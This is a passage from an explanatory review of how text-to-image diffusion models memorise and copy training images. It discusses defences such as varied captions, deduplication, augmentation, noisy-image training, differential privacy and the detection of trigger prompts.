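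Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why labels increase memorisation. They measure memorisation by how closely a model's output distribution matches a set of narrow peaks, one on each training image. A model that reproduces the distribution of one labelled group matches that group's peaks at least as well as a model of the whole dataset, because it assigns no probability to other groups.

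They count random labels as "informative" in this sense because the labels divide the data. But the theorem describes groups that grow without limit, and a very large random group has the same distribution as the whole dataset, so the theorem predicts no difference for random labels. It therefore applies better to labels such as "cat" and "dog" than to Gu and colleagues' random labels, which had the strongest effect when each label covered only a few images.

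Stable Diffusion can also return to some memorised images after the caption is removed. Sharma and Martiniani repeatedly added and removed noise, first with a prompt and then without it. Pictures of general concepts that had depended on the prompt faded fastest. Memorised training images varied widely in how long they lasted, and the most stable ones persisted without a prompt.

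## Caption randomisation as a defence

If a distinctive caption helps a model retrieve a training image, varying the caption should make that image harder to retrieve. In 2023 Somepalli and colleagues tested six ways of doing this. Some change the training captions. Others leave the trained model unchanged and alter the user's prompt just before generation. Three can be used at either point.

### What each method does to a caption

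The portrait that Stable Diffusion copied had the caption "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz". The table shows how each method could change that caption. The random-words example comes from the paper, and the others are made up for illustration.

| Method | What the program does | Possible result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple captions | Picks one of 21 captions at random: 20 by the captioning network BLIP, plus the original | "a portrait of a smiling woman" | Training |
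| Embedding noise | Keeps the words but slightly shifts the numbers that encode them | The original words | Both |
| Random caption | Replaces the whole caption with random words | "harbour seven velvet ladder" | Training |
| Random words | Replaces words with random ones, or inserts random ones | "Living in polaris the Light atrix with Ann Graham ancy Lotz turban" | Both |
| Repeated word | Inserts a second copy of a word already in the caption | "Living in the Light Graham with Ann Graham Lotz" | Both |
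| Random number | Inserts a number between 0 and 1,000,000 | "Living in the Light 52718 with Ann Graham Lotz" | Generation |

The methods also differed in how strongly they changed the captions. Embedding noise was drawn from a standard normal distribution and multiplied by 0.1, and the random caption replaced the original 40 per cent of the time. The methods that change single words attempted two changes per caption in training and four at generation. The paper gives the probability of a change as 0.1 for random words and 0.4 for repeated words and numbers.

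If that probability applied to each attempt separately, random words would have changed only 19 per cent of captions in training (1 − 0.9²) and 34 per cent of prompts at generation. Yet all five of the paper's example prompts contain four insertions. Either the examples used a stronger setting or the probability means something else, so it is unclear how much noise the training captions contained.

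### The 2023 comparison

The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the 10,000 images of LAION-10k and measured copying as before, by the 95th percentile of the outputs' SSCD scores. They tested each method without duplicates, with partial duplication (varied captions) and with full duplication (the same caption). The FID and CLIP columns are for full duplication.

| Method | No duplicates | Partial duplication | Full duplication | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
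|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.638 | 0.576 | 0.663 | 16.94 | 30.62 |
| **In training** | | | | | |
| Multiple captions | 0.420 | 0.470 | 0.470 | 16.22 | 30.03 |
| Embedding noise | 0.560 | 0.508 | 0.598 | 18.34 | 30.30 |
| Random caption | 0.565 | 0.586 | 0.580 | 15.63 | 30.57 |
| Random words | 0.638 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 16.25 | 30.76 |
| Repeated word | 0.614 | 0.643 | 0.644 | 16.26 | 30.79 |
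| **At generation** | | | | | |
| Embedding noise | 0.615 | 0.553 | 0.639 | 17.36 | 30.42 |
| Random words | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.555 | 17.75 | 29.69 |
| Repeated word | 0.576 | 0.522 | 0.602 | 16.84 | 30.13 |
| Random number | 0.556 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 17.35 | 29.74 |

Multiple captions reduced copying the most. With full duplication, the score fell from 0.663 to 0.470, so fewer than one output in 20 exceeded the usual threshold of 0.5. The two duplication columns are identical for this method because every picture has 21 captions in both cases.

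Small differences in the table mean little. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned the same model with nearly the same settings and no defence, and got 0.662, whereas the earlier team got 0.638. The smaller change from 0.663 to 0.669 with random words in training is therefore no sign of harm or benefit.

With partial duplication, random words in training raised the score from 0.576 to 0.645, and repeated words raised it to 0.643. The paper does not explain these larger changes. It gives one figure per setting, so they may still be partly due to chance.

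### Why true captions work better than added words

If a picture has 21 captions instead of one, the model trains on each pairing of picture and caption about eight times instead of about 160. The captions also have to differ from one another. For example, "A portrait of a smiling woman" shares almost nothing with "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz", and it fits many other portraits.

Random words leave most of the original caption in place and carry no information about the picture, so the model can lower its loss by ignoring them and relying on the words that recur, such as "Ann Graham Lotz". If the changes reached only 19 per cent of captions, the model also trained on the exact original caption about four times out of five. Either explanation could be why the random words didn't help, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

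When the same kind of noise is added to prompts at generation, the model has not learned to ignore it, because it trained on clean captions. The inserted words shift the prompt's encoding away from the one the model linked to the picture. Somepalli and colleagues say this disrupts the memorised connection, and the score fell from 0.663 to 0.555. Timing may not be the only reason for the difference, because the program also made twice as many attempts to change the text as it did in training.

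The other training methods mostly fit this explanation. Replacing the whole caption with a random one 40 per cent of the time lowered the score to 0.580, while repeating a word, which removes none of the original caption, lowered it only to 0.644.

Embedding noise is harder to explain, because it worked better in training (0.598) than at generation (0.639). Noise on every training step may make the encodings of similar captions overlap, so that no caption identifies its picture precisely. A single small shift at generation may be too weak to break a link that the model has already learned.

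Work on CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, gives some independent support for varied captions. *Captured by Captions* (2025) found that CLIP models trained with more captions per image memorised less and learned representations that worked better for classification. It also found that captions written by GPT-3.5 gave almost the same results as the original ones. CLIP does not generate images, so this is only indirect evidence for diffusion models.

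Defences that don't change the captions may do little to reduce copying in this setting. Shah and colleagues applied their method of training on noisy images to the same kind of fine-tuning and found no significant drop in copying, because the model still relied heavily on the text. Copying fell when they combined the method with defences that act on the text.

### What the defence costs

With full duplication, multiple captions improved FID from 16.94 to 16.22 but lowered the CLIP score from 30.62 to 30.03. The team measured FID against the training images, which favours models that copy, so an improvement alongside less copying is a good sign.

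Adding random words to prompts at generation worsened the scores more. FID rose to 17.75 and the CLIP score fell to 29.69, the lowest in that comparison. Part of the fall in CLIP score may reflect the loss of copies, which tend to match their captions well. But the inserted words can also change what the user asked for. One of the paper's examples added "cricketer" and "poutine" to the prompt "Hopped-Up Gaming: East". An average score does not show how often such additions appear in the image.

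Somepalli and colleagues recommend giving new captions to duplicated pictures before training. Developers could then use a loose test for duplicates, because a picture wrongly flagged as a duplicate would get new captions and stay in the dataset. They also suggest adding random words to prompts during generation, either as an option for users or when an output resembles a training image.

### What the team left untested

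All the scores in the comparison come from versions of a pretrained model fine-tuned on 10,000 small pictures. The team did not train models from scratch with and without varied captions, or test the method on hundreds of millions of pictures. Fine-tuning each model already took about a day on one graphics processor.

The difference in scale could make copying either less or more of a problem. A large model may train on most of its pictures only a few times, which leaves little copying for varied captions to prevent. But it may train on a heavily duplicated picture thousands of times, and 20 captions might then be too few.

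The team applied the generation-time methods to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts that included the Lotz caption. They showed examples where the output no longer matched the training picture, but did not report how often this happened. Later work has measured these methods more fully. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used random words as a baseline for newer defences, and *SolidMark* (2025) re-evaluated all four generation-time methods with planted marks.

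### More general captions

A developer can also make each caption less specific. Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite the LAION captions in a more general form, or in fewer than five words. The general version of "2-Ton Multi-Directional Roller Head Pipe Welding Stands" was "Versatile Pipe Welding Stands for Heavy-Duty Applications", and the short version was "Pipe welding stands in action", which is one word over the limit.

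To measure how general a caption was, the team averaged four scores, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A caption scored higher if it had fewer names and numbers, broader nouns ("animal" instead of "dog"), more verbs in the present tense, and more abstract terms. The first score, for example, starts from

1 − (named entities + numbers) / words

They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each set of captions.

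| Captions | Generality score | Copying | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.202 | 0.662 | 17.394 |
| General | 5.732 | 0.529 | 16.837 |
| Very short | 5.846 | 0.449 | 17.406 |

Copying fell a great deal even though each picture still had only one caption. The generality score does not explain the size of the drop very well, because it barely changed between the general and the very short captions, while copying fell by another 0.08. Caption length may matter independently of generality, because a shorter caption has fewer words that could identify a picture.

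The team's second method, dual fusion, mixes a little of another picture and its label into each training example. The other pictures came from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. In the best setting, the mixture was

image = 0.9 × training picture + 0.1 × other picture

text = 0.5 × caption + 0.5 × label of the other picture

The program mixes compressed images and encoded text rather than pixels and words. Each time it uses a picture, it randomly picks another example to mix with it, so the text paired with the picture keeps changing, much as it does with multiple captions.

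Dual fusion alone lowered the copying score to 0.416, and combining it with the very short captions lowered it to 0.374, with an FID of 15.997. Mixing images and text half and half reduced the score further, to 0.257, but raised FID to about 62, so the pictures were much worse.

Li and colleagues compare their 0.374 with 0.420 for multiple captions. The difference is about twice the gap between the two teams' undefended models, so it is modest evidence that dual fusion works better. They also report no CLIP score. A model trained on captions such as "Pipe welding stands in action" might follow a detailed prompt poorly, and FID would not measure this.

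### Captions that name objects in the picture

Region-aware prompt augmentation (RAPTA) varies captions by adding true details. Chen, Vice and colleagues designed it in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) to avoid the loss of meaning that random words cause. An object detector finds the main objects in a training picture and locates each one on a three-by-three grid. The program then fills in templates, which could turn the Lotz caption into "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz, with a person in the centre".

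CLIP scores how well each version v fits the picture, and the program picks one at random for each training step with probability

π(v) = S(v)^γ / Σ S(u)^γ

S(v) is the CLIP similarity, with negative values set to zero, and the sum covers all versions, including the original caption. A larger γ favours the best-fitting versions more strongly.

The paper reports a copy rate of 2.6 per cent for RAPTA, compared with 7.4 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 5.3 per cent for an older latent diffusion model, and 3.2 per cent for DCR, a model based on the code from the 2023 caption study. RAPTA's FID was 8.1, close to the best score among the other models, 7.9.

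These figures are weak evidence that RAPTA reduces copying. They compare it with different models, but a comparison with the same model trained in the same way on the original captions would be informative. The copy rate also comes from the team's own detector, which they tuned on about 1,200 image pairs. Most of the copied pairs shared only a style or general appearance, and only about 25 were near-copies. The rate therefore can't be compared with rates based on SSCD.

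RAPTA also had the lowest CLIP score, at 23.1, compared with 27.8 to 33.2 for the other models. The paper concludes that RAPTA improves the match between prompt and picture, but this score suggests a weaker match, a trade-off the paper acknowledges elsewhere.

RAPTA has a further weakness if recurring words identify a picture, because every version it produces contains the whole original caption. "Ann Graham Lotz" would still accompany the portrait at every training step. The multiple-captions method usually removes such words. A direct comparison of the two methods on LAION-10k would show whether this matters.

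### Do developers' machine-written captions reduce copying?

Many developers now train on machine-written captions, often several for each picture. This resembles the most successful method in the 2023 comparison, but developers adopted it mainly to make models follow prompts better. No developer appears to have published a comparison of copying with and without such captions.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, compares a model trained on original captions with one trained on an equal mix of original and machine-written captions. The mix raised the score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions, from 43.3 to 49.8 per cent. The paper also reports an extraction test, but only to measure the effect of removing near-duplicates, so the results don't show whether mixing captions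 reduced memorisation.

*Playground v3* (Liu, Akhgari and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial image model whose developers wrote six captions of different lengths for each picture and picked one at random each time the picture was used. The paper reports that this helped prevent overfitting, especially during fine-tuning on small datasets, and illustrates the benefit with varied pictures from one short prompt. This variety is encouraging because a memorised prompt tends to give the same picture every time, but it doesn't show how often the model copies training images.

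Others give different reasons for the practice:

- *Imagen 3* (2024) describes captions from several Gemini models, chosen for variety and quality of language. To limit overfitting, its developers removed duplicates and gave similar pictures less weight.
- *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports a random choice among five machine-written captions and the original web text, which improved image quality and the match with prompts.
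- *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes keeping several captions per picture, and cites earlier findings that detailed captions speed up training.

*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset of 103.8 million captioned pictures and tests captions from several captioning models. A model trained on a mix of captions from four captioners matched varied prompts better than models trained on captions from one, but its FID was worse, at 8.0 compared with 5.2 for the best single captioner. The team relied on removing duplicates to limit memorisation.

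### Are detailed captions more specific keys?

Machine-written captions could also increase copying, because a paragraph that describes one picture in detail will rarely fit another. In the earlier fine-tuning experiments, BLIP's captions caused more copying than a single caption shared by every picture, and Li and colleagues found less copying as captions became more general.

Giving each picture multiple captions reduced copying, even though most of the captions were specific descriptions. Copying seems to depend on whether the same specific text accompanies a picture every time. On LAION-10k, 21 captions per picture gave a score of 0.420, and one very short caption gave 0.449. The riskiest choice is probably a single detailed caption that the model trains on many times.

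Varying the captions may also fail if they share a distinctive word. Twenty descriptions of a famous painting may all contain its title, for example, so they could trigger memorisation as a single repeated caption would. *Memory Triggers* (2023) studied duplication at the level of words, using keywords such as "almond" and "blossoming" from captions of Van Gogh's paintings. It used ChatGPT to write new captions containing these words, then measured how often the resulting pictures resembled the originals.

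Long captions may offer some protection against copying because users rarely type a whole paragraph that matches a training caption. Developers may weaken this protection by expanding prompts automatically. In their work on *i1*, an open image model with 3 billion parameters, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on long captions did best when a language model first rewrote short prompts into paragraphs. The rewritten prompts resemble training captions in style, but the language model invents the details, so they should seldom match a particular training image. Whether such rewriting increases or reduces copying is unknown.

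One experiment with i1 shows why quality tests can't establish how much a model has memorised. The team cut the training set from 13.7 million pictures to 0.4 million but kept the number of training steps the same. Quality scores fell only slightly, and even less with five captions per picture. By the paper's figures, the model trained on each picture about 640 times, or 128 times with each of the five captions, compared with about eight times per caption in the 2023 experiments.

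The CelebA runs suggest that copying becomes widespread after 300 steps per training image. By that rule, it would become widespread long after the 500,000 steps of this experiment, but the CelebA models had no captions, so the rule may not apply here. The benchmarks mainly check whether a picture fits its prompt, so a copied picture could usually still score well. Zeng and colleagues released their model and code and used public datasets, so other researchers could train one version with one caption per picture and another with five, then run the extraction test on both.

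## Changing the training images: deduplication, augmentation and corruption

Varied captions make a training image harder to retrieve, but the image stays in the training set unchanged. Developers can also delete repeated images, alter each image slightly every time the network trains on it, add noise so that the network never receives the original, or limit how much any single image affects training.

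### Removing duplicates

Deduplication keeps one picture from each group of near-identical ones. This should reduce copying if repetition causes copying, and a controlled test in *From Modes to Memories* shows that repetition does. The researchers trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 64 of the pictures repeated between 2 and 800 times, and compared it with a released model of the same design trained without the repeats. Counting every repeat, the 64 pictures made up about a fifth of the training data, but copies of them made up a third of the output from the model trained with repeats (16,605 of 50,000 images).

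The comparison also shows that the 64 pictures were not unusually easy to memorise. Their critical scale, the highest noise level at which a picture survives repeated denoising, depended on the repetition and not on the pictures themselves. In the model trained with repeats, the critical scale was 1.62 for a picture with 400 copies and 0.14 for one that appeared once.

*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that models trained on versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in which a subset of the images was duplicated memorised that subset but still generalised on the rest.

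Deleting duplicates doesn't remove all copying, however. The team that extracted the Lotz portrait from Stable Diffusion also deduplicated CIFAR-10, deleting 5,275 of its 50,000 pictures. After retraining, they found 986 training images among about a million outputs, 23 per cent fewer than the 1,280 they had found before. The two counts may not be fully comparable, because the 1,280 came from 16 models and the paper mentions retraining only one. Still, hundreds of pictures without a close duplicate appeared in the output. The team expected deduplication to work much better on larger datasets, where they had seen a stronger link between duplication and extraction.

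OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* had already described in 2022 how early versions of the image generator DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training pictures. Staff generated images from 50,000 training captions, ranked them by similarity to the original pictures, and checked the closest matches by eye. They found a few hundred copies, nearly all simple graphics. Every copied picture had near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the data might include the same clock showing one, two and three o'clock.

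The dataset held hundreds of millions of pictures, so comparing every pair would have taken too much computation. OpenAI's program instead sorted the pictures into 1,024 clusters by appearance and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. In a test on a small part of the data, this found 85 per cent of duplicate pairs and missed those whose two pictures fell in different clusters. Clustering a different random sample moves the cluster boundaries, so the team ran the process five times, which together found 97 per cent of the pairs.

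Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, and the staff worried that this would harm the model. For example, pictures of one clock at different times may encourage copying, but they may also help a model learn to draw clocks showing different times. The staff trained two models with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the reduced dataset. Human evaluators slightly preferred the pictures generated by the model trained on the reduced dataset. That model also produced no copies from the same 50,000 captions, even when the staff compared each output with the whole training set.

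This result is good evidence that deduplication nearly eliminated common copies, because the two models differed only in their training data. It doesn't rule out rare copies, because if one output in 17,000 were a copy, a test of 50,000 outputs would still find none about one time in twenty. OpenAI also appears to have generated only one image per caption, whereas the extraction from Stable Diffusion generated 500 per caption.

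Similar methods are still in use. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) sorted the candidate training images for its image model into 16,000 clusters using their SSCD representations, and kept one image from each group of near-duplicates. This removed about 20 per cent of the candidates.

### Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1

Deduplication seemed to reduce copying in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public model trained on deduplicated data. The captions of some duplicated LAION images had triggered copies in version 1.4, but version 2.1 copied almost nothing when Somepalli and colleagues gave it the same captions.

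But version 2.1 also gave possible matches for 1.2 per cent of ordinary users' prompts. Somepalli and colleagues concluded that copying can continue even after developers greatly reduce duplication, though they knew only that the data was "at least partially" deduplicated.

The two versions also have different text encoders, and Kim and No attribute most of the improvement to that difference. They did not retrain either version with only one of the two changes, so their comparison can't separate the two effects.

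The small-model test in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* isolates the effect of deduplication, because the models differed only in whether the team had removed pictures with an SSCD similarity above 0.5. Deduplication cut suspected copies to a fifth when the team required ten matching outputs before flagging a copy, and it reduced them at every other setting too. A new text encoder can't explain that result, so deduplication probably contributed to the difference between versions 1.4 and 2.1, but nobody has measured how much.

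Tests with old prompts can't measure the effect either. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that only 39 of 500 known trigger prompts gave an SSCD score above 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3. But researchers had collected those prompts from earlier models, and Stable Diffusion 3 may have memorised different pictures.

### Flips, crops and rotations

Image augmentation alters a picture at random each time the network trains on it. The training program may flip the picture from left to right, crop it differently or rotate it by a few degrees. The network then trains on many versions of the picture, and on each one less often. If a picture comes up 160 times and the program flips it half the time, the network trains on each version about 80 times. With rotations by random angles, it almost never trains on the same version twice.

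As with varied captions, the protection from augmentation depends on stopping training early, because the ideal denoiser would still return one of the altered versions, such as a mirror image of a training picture. Even when training stops early, memorising the versions may not be much harder than memorising one picture, because they are so alike. The CIFAR-10 models that reproduced 1,280 training images had trained on mirrored pictures as well as the originals. Stable Diffusion trained on random square crops of pictures that were not square, and it still copied some of them.

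The best controlled evidence comes from medical scans. Hospitals could share generated scans for research instead of real ones, but a generated scan that copies a real one may expose the patient. Deduplication is a poor defence here. *MemControl* (2024), a paper on another way to limit copying during training, calls it impossible because different patients' scans look so similar.

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained models without captions on four collections of scans. From each model they generated as many scans as its training set contained, then searched for copies with a network that could recognise a scan even when it was flipped or rotated. They repeated the experiment with augmentation, flipping each scan half the time and rotating it by up to five degrees half the time.

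The table gives the results for the type of model that radiologists rated best overall.

| Scans | Number in training | Training scans memorised, without → with augmentation | Generated scans that were copies, without → with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT | 242 | 40.5% → 36.0% | 83.1% → 76.3% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% → 27.1% | 87.4% → 61.5% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% → 6.3% | 51.0% → 6.4% |
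| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% → 5.6% | 54.5% → 7.3% |

The fall for X-rays may be even larger than it looks. When Dar and colleagues ran the copy detector on 10,000 generated X-rays and real ones that the model had not trained on, it wrongly counted 5.9 per cent of the real ones as memorised, which is at least as high as the 5.6 per cent that remained with augmentation. But some of the flagged X-rays still closely resembled a particular patient's, with a wire missing or the letter "L" in the corner blurred. The team suggests that the model may have learned an average of the altered versions, which would remove these small details.

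Part of the improvement for brain scans may come from worse image quality, because the model trained with augmentation produced unrealistic scans, which are less likely to match real ones. Augmentation also made the knee scans generated by another type of model the team tested much worse.

Augmentation helped least with coronary scans, the smallest collection, and some of the copies were flipped or rotated versions of a patient's scan. The collections also differ in body part and resolution, so the table can't show which difference matters. *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis* (2023) found that augmentation had a larger effect on coronary scans, reducing the share of training scans memorised from 59 to 41 per cent. Even 41 per cent would be far too high for a hospital that wanted to publish the generated scans.

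Augmentation can also make copying harder to detect. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) warns that if a model trains only on altered scans, anyone checking for copies may first have to align each generated scan with each original. Sometimes a copy resembles the original in its anatomy rather than its overall appearance. In *RELICT-NI*, a study of generated brain scans, reviewers judged 90 per cent of the CT scans to be replicas but only 10 per cent of the blood vessel scans. Comparing the outlines of the arteries worked better for the vessel scans than comparing whole images.

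### Training on noisy images

Ambient Diffusion never shows the network the original pictures. Its first version used pictures with missing pixels. The training program hid more pixels and trained the network to restore them. The input did not distinguish these pixels from those missing from the start, so the network had to learn to fill in all of them.

Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024), in *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, developed a version for pictures with added noise. Suppose every training picture already contains noise of standard deviation σₙ, and the clean originals are unavailable. The program adds more noise, bringing the total to σ, and trains the network to estimate the less noisy picture it started from. If x is the noisier picture, a short calculation converts this into an estimate of the clean one:

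clean estimate = x + (less noisy estimate − x) / (1 − σₙ²/σ²)

The denominator is the fraction of the total noise variance that the program added. Take a pixel with σₙ = 1 and σ = 2. The total noise variance is 4, of which the program added 3, so the fraction is 0.75. If the noisier pixel is 2.0 and the network's estimate of the less noisy one is 1.4, removing the added noise lowers the value by 0.6. Removing all the noise should lower it by 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, so the clean estimate is 1.2.

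This works only for noise levels above σₙ. To generate a clean picture, the model must also handle lower levels, for which it has no training examples. Daras and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, called a consistency term. It requires the model's estimate of the clean picture at one noise level to equal the average of the estimates it would make after removing a little of the noise. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, only the correct denoiser satisfies both requirements.

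When fine-tuned on noisy pictures with the method, Stable Diffusion XL memorised less of the fine-tuning data than a model trained on clean pictures. Its image quality fell as the training pictures became noisier, though more slowly than with earlier methods.

The protection depends on adding noise to each picture only once. If the program drew new noise every time it used a picture, the network could average the noise away. The average of 100 noisy versions has a tenth as much noise as each version. This is why Shah and colleagues used one fixed noisy version of each picture in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The same reasoning suggests that duplicates would weaken the protection, because each duplicate would have its own noise, so developers would need to remove duplicates before adding the noise.

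### Does image quality require copying?

Training only on damaged pictures reduces copying but makes the generated images worse. Shah and colleagues designed their method to avoid this trade-off by using the clean pictures at low noise levels. They compared it with three other ways of training on small sets of face photographs from FFHQ. The table gives FID and the share of generated images similar enough to count as exact copies.

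| Training | FID, 300 faces | Copies, 300 faces | FID, 1,000 faces | Copies, 1,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 16.2 | 47.9% | 12.3 | 33.9% |
| Only pictures with missing pixels | 23.4 | 30.3% | 15.7 | 10.1% |
| Only noisy pictures | 27.9 | 10.6% | 25.6 | 6.5% |
| Noisy pictures at high noise levels, clean at low | 15.1 | 29.9% | 11.3 | 7.5% |

In the last row, with 1,000 faces, the combined method cut copying from about a third of the output to 7.5 per cent and slightly improved FID, which contradicts the claim that good images require copying. The top three rows seem to support that claim, since FID gets worse as copying falls. The team measured FID against 50,000 pictures from the wider collection, so copying a few hundred training faces would not by itself give a good score.

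The switch from clean to noisy pictures should come at an intermediate noise level. If the level is too low, the noisy pictures are almost clean and training is nearly the same as usual. If it is too high, the model learns most of the sampling process from clean pictures and can copy their layout as well as their detail.

These results show that a model can make good pictures without reproducing whole training pictures. They do not rule out a need to memorise fine detail, because the method still trains on clean pictures at low noise levels. With 3,000 faces, as with 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, there was too little copying to test whether large models benefit from the few training images they copy.

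When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on captioned pictures, the method alone lowered the 95th percentile of the similarity scores only slightly, from 0.649 to 0.636. Adding it to a defence that puts noise on the encoded captions lowered that figure from 0.573 to 0.547.

### Differential privacy

Deduplication, augmentation and Ambient Diffusion can reduce copying, but none of them guarantees that a model will not reveal a particular picture. Differential privacy gives a limited guarantee of this kind. Take any two training sets that differ in one picture, and any set S of possible trained models. Training is differentially private if

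P(the first training set gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(the second gives a model in S) + δ

Apart from a small allowance δ, often one in 100,000, training on a picture can make any outcome, including successful extraction of that picture, at most e^ε times as likely. This factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. At ε = 10 the guarantee therefore excludes very little, although the actual leakage may be much smaller than the limit.

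The differential privacy guarantee covers one entry in the dataset. If a photograph appears 100 times, the limit for the photograph as a whole uses 100ε instead of ε, so deduplication is still needed with private training.

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, the program computes a gradient for each picture, the direction in which to change the parameters to lower the loss on that picture. DP-SGD clips each gradient, meaning that it limits the gradient's size, and adds random noise to the total. No single picture can then change the parameters by much, and the noise hides the small change it does make.

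In 2023, the team that had deduplicated CIFAR-10 also tried training on it with DP-SGD. Training diverged every time and the network failed to learn, even with ε at around 50, where the privacy guarantee has almost no practical value. Gradient clipping alone or added noise alone was enough to make training fail, and the team did not find out why.

*Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* (2025) reviews some reasons private training is hard for diffusion models. The training loss varies a lot because each step uses randomly drawn noise. Developers normally average out this variation by taking many steps with small batches, but under DP-SGD every step uses up part of the privacy budget. Larger networks also tend to have larger gradients, so they need more added noise. Later methods use very large batches and average the loss over several draws of noise for the same picture.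 These difficulties don't fully explain the failures of 2023, because training also failed when gradients were clipped but no privacy noise was added.

Most recent methods first train a model on public images without privacy protection, then fine-tune it on private images with DP-SGD, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains. Some fine-tune in the smaller latent space, which takes less computation. The dp-promise method uses the noise that diffusion training already adds to images. At high noise levels, this noise provides part of the privacy guarantee, so the model can train at those levels without DP-SGD.

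The effect of stricter privacy on image quality depends on the data. *DP-DocLDM* (2025) describes a differentially private model that generates images of documents. Tightening the privacy budget ε from 10 to 1 made FID only slightly worse on one collection but much worse on the other.

*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) reports that a model trained on bedroom photographs under a stricter privacy limit (ε = 0.5) produced only images with severely distorted colours. A weaker form of privacy, which treats a blurred version of each photograph as public and protects only the remaining detail, gave sharp images with an FID of about 42, compared with 26.5 without privacy. The researchers think this worked partly because they had 3 million training photographs and used batches of more than 16,000.

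Diffusion models may also leak more than GANs under the same formal privacy guarantee. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) compared the two at ε = 1, 5 and 10 and found that GANs resisted membership inference better. Models with the same guarantee can leak different amounts because ε limits the worst possible leakage and does not measure how much actually occurs.

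The public training stage is the main weakness of current methods in preventing the copying of web images. The pictures extracted from Stable Diffusion came from the open web, and developers using this approach would normally treat such pictures as public data and leave them unprotected. Protecting them would require private training from the start on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, which none of these experiments attempted.

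## Preventing copies in a trained model: tests on known trigger prompts

Cleaner data and varied captions only help models that have not yet been trained. A company that has already released a model needs another way to stop the copies. Midjourney tried a simple method, banning prompts containing "Afghan" so that users would not get near-copies of a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* points out that the ban did not stop the model from recreating the photograph.

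Other defences change how the model processes a prompt, or edit the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers test nearly all of them the same way. They take a list of trigger prompts, usually Webster's 500 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and generate several images from each with the defence switched on. They then measure the SSCD similarity between each generated image and the training image that the prompt reproduces without the defence.

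A model that returned only a grey square would have a low similarity score, so the tests also include the CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches the prompt. They often include ImageReward too, the output of a network trained to predict which images people prefer. Most defences have a strength setting, and raising it usually lowers both similarity and the CLIP score. Defences are therefore best compared by how well their images match the prompt at the same level of similarity.

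### Detecting a trigger prompt

Guidance combines two noise estimates, one made with the prompt and one without it, and the text signal is the difference between them. With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise largely determines the picture's layout. A trigger prompt produces the same picture from almost any starting noise, so its text signal should be unusually strong.

Wen, Liu and colleagues turned this into a detector in 2024. It computes

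d = average over sampling steps of ‖ε_with − ε_without‖

and flags the prompt if d is above a chosen threshold. The sampler needs both estimates anyway, so the detector adds almost no work.

Wen and colleagues tested the detector on the 500 trigger prompts and 2,000 others, which included photo captions, users' prompts and random strings. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. The detector caught 76 per cent of the trigger prompts from the first step of generating a single image, which took 0.2 seconds. Averaging over the first ten steps raised this to 94 per cent. The older approach of generating many images and looking for repeats caught 53 per cent with 32 images and took 79 seconds.

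Joo and colleagues got a weaker result with the first-step detector. When they set it to flag 1 per cent of 500 ordinary prompts, it caught 52 per cent of the trigger prompts. The two teams used different ordinary prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

The text signal can also show which words cause the copying. Wen and colleagues calculated how much a small change to each word's encoding would alter the signal. Changing the two words with the largest effect often stopped the copying, while much larger changes to other words did not. In one example, the model still produced the copy after they removed the artist's name. Some of the important words were symbols or seemed trivial, so a person would not suspect them. A service could use this method to tell a user which words to change.

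### Weakening the link between prompt and picture

Wen and colleagues' own defence adjusts the encoding of the user's prompt without changing its words. Before sampling starts, the program gradually changes the encoding to reduce the text signal at the first denoising step. It stops once the signal reaches a target, so that the encoding stays close to the original meaning. A lower target protects better against copying, but the image matches the prompt less closely. The adjustment took at most six seconds.

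Another defence acts on cross-attention, the part of the denoiser through which the prompt affects the image. For each region of the image, cross-attention gives every position in the encoded prompt a weight, and the region receives information from each position in proportion to that weight. For trigger prompts, most of the weight tends to fall on a few positions. A method from 2024, usually called cross-attention scaling, shifts weight to the marker that opens every prompt. Because the weights sum to 1, this leaves less for the words that trigger the copy.

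Joo and colleagues instead spread each position's weight over its neighbours, using a bell-shaped curve. They then double the weights on the prompt's words and divide those on the unused positions after the prompt by ten.

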